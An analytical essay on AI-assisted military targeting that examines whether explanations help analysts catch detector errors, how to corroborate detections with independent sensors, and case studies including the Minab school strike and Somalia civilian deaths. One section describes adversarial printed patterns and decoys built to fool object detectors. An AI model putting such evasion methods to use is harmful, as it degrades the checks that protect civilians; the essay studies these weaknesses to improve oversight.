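An explanation can accurately reflect how a detector works without helping an operator spot its mistakes. To test whether explanations help, researchers have to show people right and wrong outputs, with and without explanations, and record which ones they accept. Explanations help people catch errors only if people reject more of the wrong outputs when they see explanations, without also rejecting more of the right ones.

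### Why accuracy and trust are poor measures

Suppose analysts review 100 launcher detections, 80 of them right and 20 wrong:

| | Right detections accepted (of 80) | Wrong detections accepted (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 | 8 |
| With explanations | 72 | 13 |

Without explanations, the analysts make the correct decision on 72 detections, accepting 60 real ones and rejecting 12 false alarms. With explanations, they get 79 right, accepting 72 real ones and rejecting 7 false alarms. They would probably say they trust the detector more, but they also accept 13 false alarms instead of 8. The explanations have only made them more willing to agree with the detector. An analyst who accepted every box without looking would have done slightly better, with 80 correct decisions.

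The gain in accuracy also depends on the mix of right and wrong detections. In the earlier example of 50 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, 45 detections were right and 199 were wrong. If the analysts accepted the same shares of each in this case as well, the explanations would lower their accuracy from 63% to 45%.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in many early studies of explanations, the AI alone was more accurate than people working with it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with an AI that explained its answers, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Any display that persuaded people to agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy.

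Counts like these can be used to judge explanations over many outputs, but not to judge an operator on a single one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. When unsure, the person should accept the AI's answer, even though the AI will occasionally be wrong.

### Experiments with reviews, mazes and birds

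Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that blindly agreeing with it would be less rewarding. The 1,626 online workers they recruited either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review or a short argument for an answer.

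On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and score reached 89%, and those who also saw the words supporting that answer highlighted reached 88%. No type of explanation was significantly better than the score alone on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

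The exception was book reviews, where explanations raised people's accuracy by 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found those mistakes easy to see and learned to rely on the AI less. Participants found out after every answer whether they had been right, which analysts rarely do.

The researchers also tried showing evidence against the AI's answer whenever its score was low. People then agreed less often with uncertain answers, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Even so, when an expert had written these explanations, 70% of the people judging beer reviews called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only scores.

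Explanations worked better in an experiment where they made mistakes easier to find. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 online participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so participants could find the error by tracing the line.

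In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong exits. In 50 by 50 mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. Their overall accuracy also rose, which suggests they had not just become more suspicious of every answer. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but were harder to follow, and people did no better with them than with no explanation.

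Two other changes reduced mistakes in the large mazes. People accepted fewer wrong exits when they were paid 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer. The 15 people shown a route that turned blue after crossing a wall accepted no wrong exits. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the value of being right.

This is good evidence that over-reliance isn't inevitable, but the mazes were unusually well suited to explanations because the researchers' software could identify exactly where a route broke the rules. Nobody can program a launcher detector to highlight the part of an image that proves a supposed missile is a water tank.

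Explanations of images gave people much less to check. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four explanation methods, mostly on photographs of birds, in 19 studies with 50 online participants each. They removed the species names so that participants had to judge each prediction from its explanation. The methods were Grad-CAM; ProtoPNet; BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches of the picture; and ProtoTree, which checks for stored patches one after another.

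| Explanation of bird pictures | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72% | 67% |
| BagNet | 76% | 58% |
| ProtoPNet | 73% | 54% |
| ProtoTree | 66% | 63% |

In the example with 244 launcher detections, review by analysts who accepted detections at the Grad-CAM rates would raise precision from 18% to only 20%. At the ProtoPNet rates, precision would reach 24%.

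In a harder task, participants saw four possible answers for one bird, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. With Grad-CAM, they succeeded 71% of the time when the model's own answer was right and 26% of the time when it was wrong, which is about as often as by guessing. Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between participants' confidence in a prediction and how well the heat map covered the object, a common measure of a map's quality.

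No group judged the predictions without explanations, so these results do not show that explanations made people more trusting. With the names removed, such a group would have had no basis for judging. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) adds that the study hid the similarity values that prototype models calculate and grouped the stored patches by class, although many of these models do not group them that way. The figures for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree may therefore be too pessimistic. Bird experts might also have done better, and so might analysts who know the vehicles in their images.

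### DARPA's user studies and the pooled evidence

*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 DARPA slide presentation by Turek, gives a more hopeful summary of the explainable AI programme's user studies. About 10,800 participants worked through an experiment unsupervised, and 1,900 with a researcher's guidance. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. These last two findings fit the maze experiments.

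Turek also reports that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. This conflicts with the results for beer reviews and logic questions, but the slides give no effect sizes, so readers can't tell how large or consistent the benefit was.

In one of the programme's studies, radiologists saw example X-rays chosen to explain an AI's diagnoses of collapsed lungs. They could then predict the AI's diagnosis better than they could diagnose the condition themselves. An analyst might likewise learn to predict when a detector will label a vehicle a launcher, but still be unable to tell whether the label is correct.

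Larger reviews have examined more broadly whether people and AI do better together than apart. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, with a Hedges' g of −0.23 (the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results). Combining them tended to improve performance where people were better than the AI and reduce it where the AI was better.

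Two years later, far more evidence supported the same conclusion. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that software updates as new studies appear, covers 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35).

Neither review's overall figure isolates the effect of explanations. The figures do show why a contractor should not test explanations only against unaided analysts, since almost any competent detector would pass that test. If analysts still identify objects better than the detector, as in the 2024 Maven tests, the pattern found by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests that combining the two should help. If the detector is better, the combination may do worse than the detector alone. That would not be a reason to remove analysts from a strike decision, which depends on much more than identifying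 the object.

### Explanations that let the operator check the answer

Fok and Weld propose that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. They compare this to problems in computer science whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. Finding a way through a large maze takes a long search, but anyone can follow a marked route and see whether it crosses a wall. By contrast, a list of the factors that most influenced a prediction describes how the model reached its answer, but the person still has to work out whether the answer is right.

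They sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. It did in five, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the person and AI together failed to beat both. In the remaining three they succeeded, but they did equally well when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence score.

Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were already public, so the striking pattern in the table illustrates the theory more than it tests it. The five successes were a maze task and four question-answering tasks. The table's three results on classifying images, where the explanations were heat maps, prototypes or similar training examples, were not among the successes.

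A heat map that is bright over the truck's water tank fails Fok and Weld's test because it would look much the same over a real missile. A more useful display would put the detection beside a reference picture of the launcher at the same angle and scale. It could also show the vehicle's measured length and its height, calculated from its shadow. If the launcher is 12 metres long and the truck is 8, the analyst can reject the detection within seconds.

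A length of 12 metres would not confirm the detection, because a water truck can be that long and an enemy can build a decoy that size. Fok and Weld call this one-sided verification. In the maze, a route that passes through a wall is wrong, but another route may still exist. A check that can only rule detections out can still help an operator a lot, provided nobody treats passing it as proof.

Comparing the software's label with other possible labels may also help. Fok and Weld suggest that someone trying to find the nearest of three exits would get little help from a route to one exit, but could find the answer by comparing the shortest routes to all three. For the truck, the software could show reference pictures and dimensions for a launcher, a water truck and a crane. Bansal and colleagues found that explaining two competing answers did not significantly improve accuracy, but their explanations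 were highlighted words and arguments, which readers still had to interpret.

For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than whether the person can check the answer. If the detector never used the truck's length, the display would not faithfully explain its calculation, but it would still help the person see the mistake. Faithfulness matters more to a developer looking for faults in the model.

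A faithful explanation can even lead an analyst to reject a correct detection. Suppose the map shows that the model relied on the concrete rather than the vehicle, but the vehicle is a launcher. The analyst may dismiss a real threat because the model identified it for a bad reason. If she avoids that mistake, she still has to identify the vehicle herself, so the map saves her no work on that detection. It may still help her choose which detections to check closely when she has hundreds to review and time for only a few.

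Checking a detection against an image also requires that the image show the relevant information. At 50 centimetres per pixel, a feature that distinguishes a launch tube from a water tank may be too small to see. Whether a truck belongs to an army or to a farmer may not be visible at any resolution. Fok and Weld make a similar point about predicting which defendants will reoffend, which depends partly on things that are not in the data. An explanation drawn from the same image cannot supply the missing information, so the operator needs another source.

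### Whether operators need explanations at all

Lindelauf and Meerveld are among the specialists who want armed forces to use explainable AI, and both the Pentagon and the International Committee of the Red Cross have named explainability as a factor in responsible use. The main argument for it is that it helps operators control a system. Operators who cannot tell why a system produces its outputs may not foresee the conditions in which it will fail, so they cannot avoid using it in those conditions. Using it anyway could be negligent if they can foresee that its unpredictability is dangerous. Investigators would also struggle to establish what went wrong after a failure.

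In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) accept most of these worries but prefer a different remedy. In their hypothetical example, an opaque system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human reviewing the video sees that the person has no weapon and prevents a tragedy. The reviewer needs footage clear enough to check the flag, but does not need to know why the system raised it. The example fits Fok and Weld's theory well, although the same footage would not help the reviewer decide whether the person was a fighter.

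Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations are mainly valuable to designers and troubleshooters, who can use them to find faults before deployment and to repair systems that start to malfunction. DARPA's results support this part of the argument. Turek reports that people with an explanation tool were better than automated systems alone at finding image classifiers that someone had secretly tampered with. Another technique, derived from explanation methods, raised a model's accuracy on similar types of aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9%.

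Wood thinks operators mostly need to predict when a system will fail, which they can learn to do without knowing why it fails. A short explanation may leave out the factor that caused an error, while a full one may take too long to read in combat and require a computer scientist's training. Explanations could also make commanders think that anyone who reads them carefully can run the system, or that someone with experience of one system can switch easily to another. Explainability would then become a formality, and armed forces might neglect the training that operators need.

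Wood instead proposes treating the people who work with opaque systems as handlers, like soldiers who work with combat dogs. A handler cannot see into a dog's mind but knows from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. Wood can recognize six ways the family dog sniffs, including one that means it has found food and is trying to reach it first. Telling a stranger that this kind of sniffing is faster and more frantic would not help much, because the stranger does not know how the dog normally sniffs.

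In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood follows the proposal through the life of a system:

- During training, future handlers learn what data developers use, watch the system make mistakes and try to trick it.
- In operations, they decide whether conditions are suitable for using the system, stop a strike if they are not, and bear responsibility for the result.
- Afterwards, they help technicians to find faults and have a say in how the system is retrained.

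A military could assign a few analysts to one image detector for years and have them test it on decoys, snow and unfamiliar trucks. An analyst might notice that the detector marks water trucks as launchers whenever they stand on concrete, and would then doubt such a detection before opening any heat map. Bansal and colleagues' results on book reviews give this some indirect support, since participants seem to have learned from the AI's obvious mistakes when to distrust it.

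Wood acknowledges several limits to the analogy. A fault in networked software can spread to many weapons at once, while a dog's mistake stays local. Handlers have to look for different signs of error, because dogs err out of fear or excitement and models err because of bad or poisoned data. People also grow attached to machines, and Wood cites a report of a bomb disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

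A handler learns about a dog by seeing what it does, but an analyst who rejects a detector's box may never find out what was there. Without that feedback, she can become more confident without becoming more skilled. A handler's feel for a model may also be out of date once the model is retrained, which contractors sometimes did overnight for Ukraine. Wood and Rebera themselves note that developers may replace a model before anyone has fully reviewed it. In a place that is new to both the handler and the model, familiarity can make her more careful, but it can't help her decide which detections to reject.

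A combat dog has a dedicated handler, whereas the detectors behind a platform like Maven serve many users who had no part in training them. Armed forces could place a handler in each targeting team, but the other members would still need some way to question a detection. Wood's objection about time is also weaker for these teams than for air defence crews, who may have only seconds. A team that builds a target record through several stages of approval can examine disputed detections more closely.

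One of Wood's own examples suggests that better displays could help. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with an advanced air defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood attributes this to failures of teamwork, not to a lack of explanations. But according to the account Wood quotes, overconfidence in the system and a poor interface between crew and machine also contributed. An interface that helps a crew check an identification quickly would address part of that failure, and Fok and Weld recommend something similar.

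The experiments cannot settle the dispute, because they tested online workers who had used a system for minutes rather than months. But they count against requiring an explanation for every detection. Heat maps could satisfy that rule without helping anyone catch a false alarm. A requirement that operators be able to check the object's size, shape and likely alternatives would be easier to defend, and armed forces could test whether it worked.

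In a footnote to *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood concedes that explanations could help a handler who already knows a system well or give them a false sense of security, and that only research on real teams can show which. Such a study would need four groups: experienced and inexperienced analysts, each with and without explanations. All would judge the same images, whose contents the researchers already know, within a realistic time limit. If one group accepted 40% of false alarms and another accepted 30%, the researchers would need about 350 independent judgements of wrong detections from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need enough correct detections to see whether analysts were rejecting more of those too.

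## Corroborating a detection with other sensors and up-to-date records

An operator who cannot tell from the picture whether a detection is correct can check it against other evidence, such as a radar image, an intercepted signal, a report from the ground or a recent record of the site. Evidence that agrees with the detection corroborates it if the evidence and the detector are prone to errors with different causes. Two sources that make the same mistake can make a wrong detection look well supported, so the operator needs to know where each source got its information.

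### Multiplying the odds

In the launcher example, the detector marked 45 real launchers and 199 other vehicles as launchers, a precision of 18%. Suppose a radar system then examines all 244 marked vehicles. In tests, it classified 80% of real launchers and 10% of other vehicles as launchers.

The likelihood ratio measures how much such a report adds:

likelihood ratio = chance of the report if the vehicle is a launcher ÷ chance of the report if it is not

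new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

For the radar, the ratio is 80 ÷ 10, or 8. The odds rise from 45 to 199 to 360 to 199, and precision rises to 64%. Counting vehicles gives the same answer:

| Radar result | Launchers | Other vehicles | Chance of a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| Reports a launcher | 36 | 20 | 64% |
| Reports no launcher | 9 | 179 | 5% |

As the last row shows, if the radar examines a vehicle and finds no launcher, that is evidence against the detection, with a likelihood ratio of 20 ÷ 90, or about 0.2. This evidence is easy to neglect, and an operator who counts only the reports that support the detection will overestimate the chance of a launcher. If the radar never examined the vehicle, its lack of a report is not evidence either way.

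Requiring both systems to agree lowers the share of launchers found from 90% to 72%, because the radar fails to confirm 9 of the 45 that the detector finds. A unit under missile attack may not accept that loss when deciding where to send a drone, but it has more reason to accept it when deciding what to strike. To reach a precision of 90%, the unit would need another independent source with a likelihood ratio of about 5.

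### When two sources share an error

The figure of 64% assumes that the radar is wrong about only 10% of the 199 vehicles that the detector had already marked wrongly. But the detector picked those vehicles because they resemble launchers, and whatever misled it may also mislead the radar. The full formula for two sources takes this into account:

odds after both = odds before × (chance of report 1 if launcher ÷ chance of report 1 if not) × (chance of report 2 if launcher and report 1 was positive ÷ chance of report 2 if not launcher and report 1 was positive)

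Precision depends heavily on how many of the detector's false alarms the radar repeats. The table keeps the radar's 80% recall and changes only that share:

| Share of the 199 false alarms that the radar repeats | Precision after both |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64% |
| 30% | 38% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 80% | 18% |

In the last row, the radar confirms false alarms as often as real launchers, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it adds no information. A source that copies the detector adds none either, because it repeats all 45 correct detections and all 199 false ones, and precision stays at 18%.

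Testers can measure how much two sensors' errors overlap by running the second sensor on vehicles that the first one wrongly marked. The second sensor's false-alarm rate on ordinary vehicles does not measure this overlap, although test reports are more likely to include it.

Sources can depend on each other in ways that an operator does not see on the screen:

- Two models may examine the same picture, so one misleading shadow affects both.
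- Two models may examine different pictures but share training data, including any wrong labels.
- Two intelligence reports may both rely on one database entry or one informant.
- An analyst may know what the detector found before judging the second picture, and see a launcher because she expects one.
- Both sources may be equally old, so they agree about where a launcher stood yesterday.
- A written summary may restate an earlier report without naming it.
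- An enemy may have built a decoy that fools both sensors.

A platform that puts many data sources on one map can make this problem worse. Three symbols at one spot look like three pieces of evidence, even if two of them were derived from the first. An operator should be able to open each symbol and see the original sensor, the time of collection and any earlier report it is based on.

Recording only the sources that agree with a detection also creates false support. Suppose a model labels an ordinary truck as a launcher, and an analyst checks ten weak sources, each with an independent 10% chance of wrongly suggesting a launcher. There is a 65% chance that at least one will. If she records only the sources that suggest a launcher, the target file will show a detection and an apparent confirmation, so she should record all ten results.

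### Decoys, camouflage and misleading patterns

Enemies benefit from making sources agree on the wrong answer. Decoy vehicles cause false alarms, and camouflage causes missed detections. A newer method uses printed patterns that researchers have optimised by computer to disrupt a particular detector.

Decoys can fool people as well as software. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that wooden Ukrainian replicas of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks, after Russian drones spotted them and passed on their locations. An American diplomat told the newspaper that Russia had claimed to have hit more of the launchers than the United States had sent. Comparing claimed hits with the known stock is a useful check because a total above that stock means some claims are wrong, though it does not show which ones.

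Newsweek reported in 2000 that US Air Force investigators who searched Kosovo on foot and by helicopter after the 1999 war found evidence for only 58 of the 744 strikes that NATO had counted as confirmed. NATO defended a much higher count. Decoys were one possible reason for the gap, but the Serbs could also have removed wrecks. The figures therefore cannot be used as an error rate for decoys, but they show how far counts from the air and from the ground can differ.

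In the launcher example, suppose the enemy adds 50 decoys and the detector marks 90% of them, the same percentage as for real launchers. It would then produce 45 correct detections and 244 false ones.

| Evidence | Launchers | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 45 | 244 | 16% |
| Detector and a radar that the decoys fool | 36 | 56 | 39% |
| Detector and a radar that the decoys do not fool | 36 | 24 | 60% |

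The radar in the middle row still removes most of the ordinary false alarms, but launchers and decoys pass in equal numbers. Adding more sensors with the same weakness could not raise precision above 50%. To do better, the unit needs a source that responds differently to a launcher and a decoy.

In 2019, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé added computer-made patterns to photographs of people and counted how many people a common detector still found. It found 87% as many as in the unaltered photographs when the patch was random noise, and 26% as many with the most effective pattern. In 2020, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues tested the idea on aerial pictures of large military assets and found that a pattern covering a small part of an object could prevent a detector from finding it. Neither study gives a rate for satellite pictures of launchers, because both tested particular detectors and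 the first used photographs of people at close range. Distance, lighting and weather all make a printed pattern harder to reproduce in an image taken from above.

The best second source depends on the deception:

| Deception | Effect on the detector | Source most likely to expose it | Where that source can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | False alarm, sometimes with a high score | Infrared, radar, or repeated pictures that show whether the vehicle moves | Good decoys also imitate heat or radar returns, and real launchers may stay parked |
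| Camouflage | Missed vehicle | Infrared, radar, or tracks leading to a hiding place | Some covers also reduce heat and radar returns |
| Pattern aimed at a detector | Missed or mislabelled vehicle | A person looking at the picture, or a different kind of sensor | Nobody may look where the software has drawn no box |

People are good at catching patterns made to fool a detector, because a truck with a strange print on its roof still looks like a truck to them. They lose that advantage with a realistic decoy. A second model may not be a reliable check on either, since patterns that fool one detector sometimes fool others.

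### The vehicle near Barisha

Sensors that expose a decoy can show that a vehicle is real, but they may not make its military status any clearer. The 2019 strike near Barisha, on a vehicle that Maven had detected during the raid on al-Baghdadi's compound, is an example.

Shabibi places the vehicle about 300 metres from the raid and notes that most US surveillance was on the compound. The survivor, Barakat, told NPR that two friends were driving him home and they had bought coffee on the way. Helicopters then attacked, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Manson's book.

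The detector gave strong evidence that there was a vehicle, and a helicopter crew could confirm it by sight. Whether its occupants were fighters is a separate question. The likelihood ratio for that question compares how often the detector marks vehicles carrying fighters with how often it marks vehicles carrying farm workers. If the vehicles are alike, the two rates are equal, so the ratio is 1 and the detection does not change the odds that the occupants were fighters.

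The vehicle's location mattered more than its detection. A vehicle close to Baghdadi's compound during a raid was more likely to carry fighters than one in a distant town. But a resident driving home would have been in the same place, so the commander would still have needed evidence to tell the two apart. Earlier video could have shown whether the vehicle had come from an armed position or an olive press, but it may not have existed because most surveillance was aimed elsewhere. Without that video, no number of sensors confirming the vehicle would have shown whether its occupants were fighters.

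### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

One strike cannot show whether AI made civilian harm more or less common. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, looked for a wider pattern in Somalia, where US special operators began using Maven in December 2017, according to Manson. The analysis, which Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026, compares Airwars' records for the two years before that date with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts, from which the deaths per strike follow:

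| Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for around 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

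The change in harm per strike is less certain than the change in the number of strikes. One in seven of the first 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of the later 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, chance alone could produce such a difference. A single strike that kills many people can also change the deaths per strike considerably.

According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars builds its Somalia database from US Africa Command statements, news reports, photos, videos, social media posts, and military documents that journalists obtained under freedom of information law. The database includes harm that official counts miss. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived summary of the whole campaign since 2007, estimated 91 to 167 civilian deaths, while US forces had confirmed 5. That estimate covers only incidents that US forces confirmed or for which Airwars judged the reporting to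 be fair. The November minimums total 104 for four years alone, so they apparently include incidents with weaker evidence.

Some of the strikes may not have been American. According to an analysis published by Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, Airwars may attribute attacks by other forces to the United States even when sources do not directly implicate it. That warning concerned a later period, when several forces were operating in the country. Such errors would distort the before-and-after comparison only if they were more common on one side of December 2017.

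Changes in the rules for strikes are a bigger obstacle to blaming Maven. In March 2017 the press reported that President Trump had declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Under Obama, US forces could generally target suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab only if they posed a threat to the United States. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, the new directive allowed Africa Command to kill anyone it judged to be a member, with less coordination between military and intelligence agencies before strikes. The administration also loosened a requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

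These changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one without any AI. The directive came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period includes some months under the looser rules. Splitting the data at March 2017 as well as December 2017 would help separate the directive's effects from Maven's, though the months in between might contain too few strikes to support a firm conclusion.

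Maven may still have contributed. It was meant to find more targets and speed up targeting, so its developers would have expected strikes to rise if it worked. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts, which suggests that the military was more willing to try unproven software there. But Bot Mutiny reports The Intercept's own caution that firm conclusions about AI's role are almost impossible because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Researchers would need to compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules.

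The same gap in the data undermines the opposite claim, which Palantir made to Airwars and The Intercept, that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Shabibi found no evidence from Somalia that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the counts show that reported civilian deaths did not fall sharply after it arrived. But the counts cannot show whether deaths would have risen even further without it.

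### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from Iran's regular army. The building had once been inside the base. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported* found that a wall separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. Another wall, separating a nearby clinic from the base, went up between 2022 and 2023.

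Other signs of the change were visible from above. The school had its own entrance, a playground and sports markings. It was also easy to find online, with active social media accounts and its own website, according to a Reuters investigation that Air Force Times cites.

US intelligence databases still listed the site as an IRGC facility, although at least one analyst had noticed the mistake. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites LA Times reporting, this analyst flagged the changes in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. More than six years later, the correction had not reached that database.

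The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reported in July that officials had also received repeated, more general warnings to re-verify old intelligence about targets in Iran, according to three sources who spoke to CNN. The sources said that skipping this work had directly contributed to the strike.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, cruise missiles hit the school, two of them according to a UN fact-finding mission. The strikes also hit the clinic and most of the buildings in the neighbouring compound. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in satellite imagery at Middlebury College, told NPR that the pictures showed "very precise targeting". The weapons seem to have hit the places planners chose, and the mistake was in choosing the school as a target.

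Counts of the dead differ:

| Source of the count | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in the days after the strike | 165 |
| UN and Iranian officials, March | At least 168, more than 100 of them under 12 |
| Klare, May | Over 170, mostly students |
| UN communication citing information it had received, July | At least 168 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157, including 123 children |
| O'Connor, November | 156, including 120 children |

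Livingstone (2026) gives the March figure in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, and EconoTimes (2026) gives the July and fact-finding figures in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*. The UN did not present the July number as a final count. The later totals are somewhat lower, but by every count, the strike was one of the deadliest known mistakes of the war.

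The United States has not officially accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Video and missile fragments point to Tomahawk cruise missiles, which only the United States is known to operate in this conflict, according to Just Security.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the Iran school strike. The inquiry began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) covered a public call on 13 July for the findings to be released. On 13 October, Representative Jason Crow wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to ask for a release date. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that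 senior officials planned to hold the findings until after the midterm elections. The elections have since passed without a release, so what the public knows about the inquiry comes from unnamed officials.

### Two accounts of AI's part

The first reports mostly blamed people. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that officials doubted new technology was the cause and suspected an ordinary human mistake. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gave a fuller account, drawing on former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign. They thought the compound was probably a deliberate target, one that planners select in advance. Central Command had compiled its list of such targets over decades, and military lawyers reviewed it. The military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas here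 people had failed to notice changes in satellite pictures or to record public information about the school.

Albergotti's sources thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since software can compare images in detail and search far more documents than a human team can.

In September Bloomberg published a different account from people involved in the internal review. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) lists old intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems as the failures they described. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Work on proposed target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

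Both accounts trace the error to an old record that people failed to correct, but they differ over what happened next. Bloomberg's September account deserves more weight on that point because its sources took part in the inquiry. Albergotti's sources spoke less than three weeks after the strike, and some knew only parts of the campaign. However, Bloomberg's sources are also unnamed, and outsiders cannot check their statements against the findings.

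If the September account is right, Maven's recommendation may have looked like corroboration when it only repeated the old record. If Maven recommended the site because the database listed it as an IRGC facility, it would have made the same recommendation whether the building held sailors or schoolchildren. The recommendation's likelihood ratio would then have been 1, so it would have given an officer who had already seen the record no additional evidence.

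The role of language models is also unclear. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither report shows that Claude handled the record for the school.

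David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Both accounts are compatible with this. To judge how much AI contributed, investigators would have to find out whether staff skipped a check because Maven had recommended the site or would have skipped it anyway.

### The check that would have caught the error

The error concerned how people used the building, so somebody had to check the record itself. Checking the detector would not have helped, and radar would only have confirmed that the building was there.

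The most direct test was to compare a current satellite picture with one from the time of the original classification. The wall alone should have prompted an analyst to ask whether the building still belonged to the base, and a playground and sports markings would have suggested that it did not.

Some invented numbers show how much such signs could outweigh the record. Suppose planners were 95% sure that the site was military, which is odds of 19 to 1. Suppose also that a separate entrance, a wall and a playground appear together at half of all schools near bases but at only one in 100 military buildings. The likelihood ratio in favour of a school is 50, and the odds become 19 to 50. The chance that the site is military falls from 95% to 28%, before anyone has searched for the school's name. (A base may also have a playground for families, so the one-in-100 figure matters a great deal.)

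An online search would have been quicker. According to Albergotti, even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. The online evidence was also more independent of the old record than another military report would have been, because the school and its neighbours produced it for their own reasons. An enemy could invent a school online to protect a base, but an analyst could compare the listing with ten years of changes on the ground, which a false listing would not explain.

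The military could have made these comparisons. Human reviewers normally look over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. Albergotti's sources said that a reviewer who saw only the current picture and the outdated record would have had little reason to doubt the target.

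That procedure puts the steps in the wrong order for an old target. Comparing current images with earlier ones reveals the anomaly, so the comparison should not depend on somebody noticing an anomaly first. If each comparison took ten minutes, checking 1,000 sites would take 167 hours, which about 21 people could finish in one eight-hour shift. Planners could have done most of that work before the war, because fixed targets stay on their lists for years. Civilian-harm specialists might have made the same checks, but they did not assess the site.

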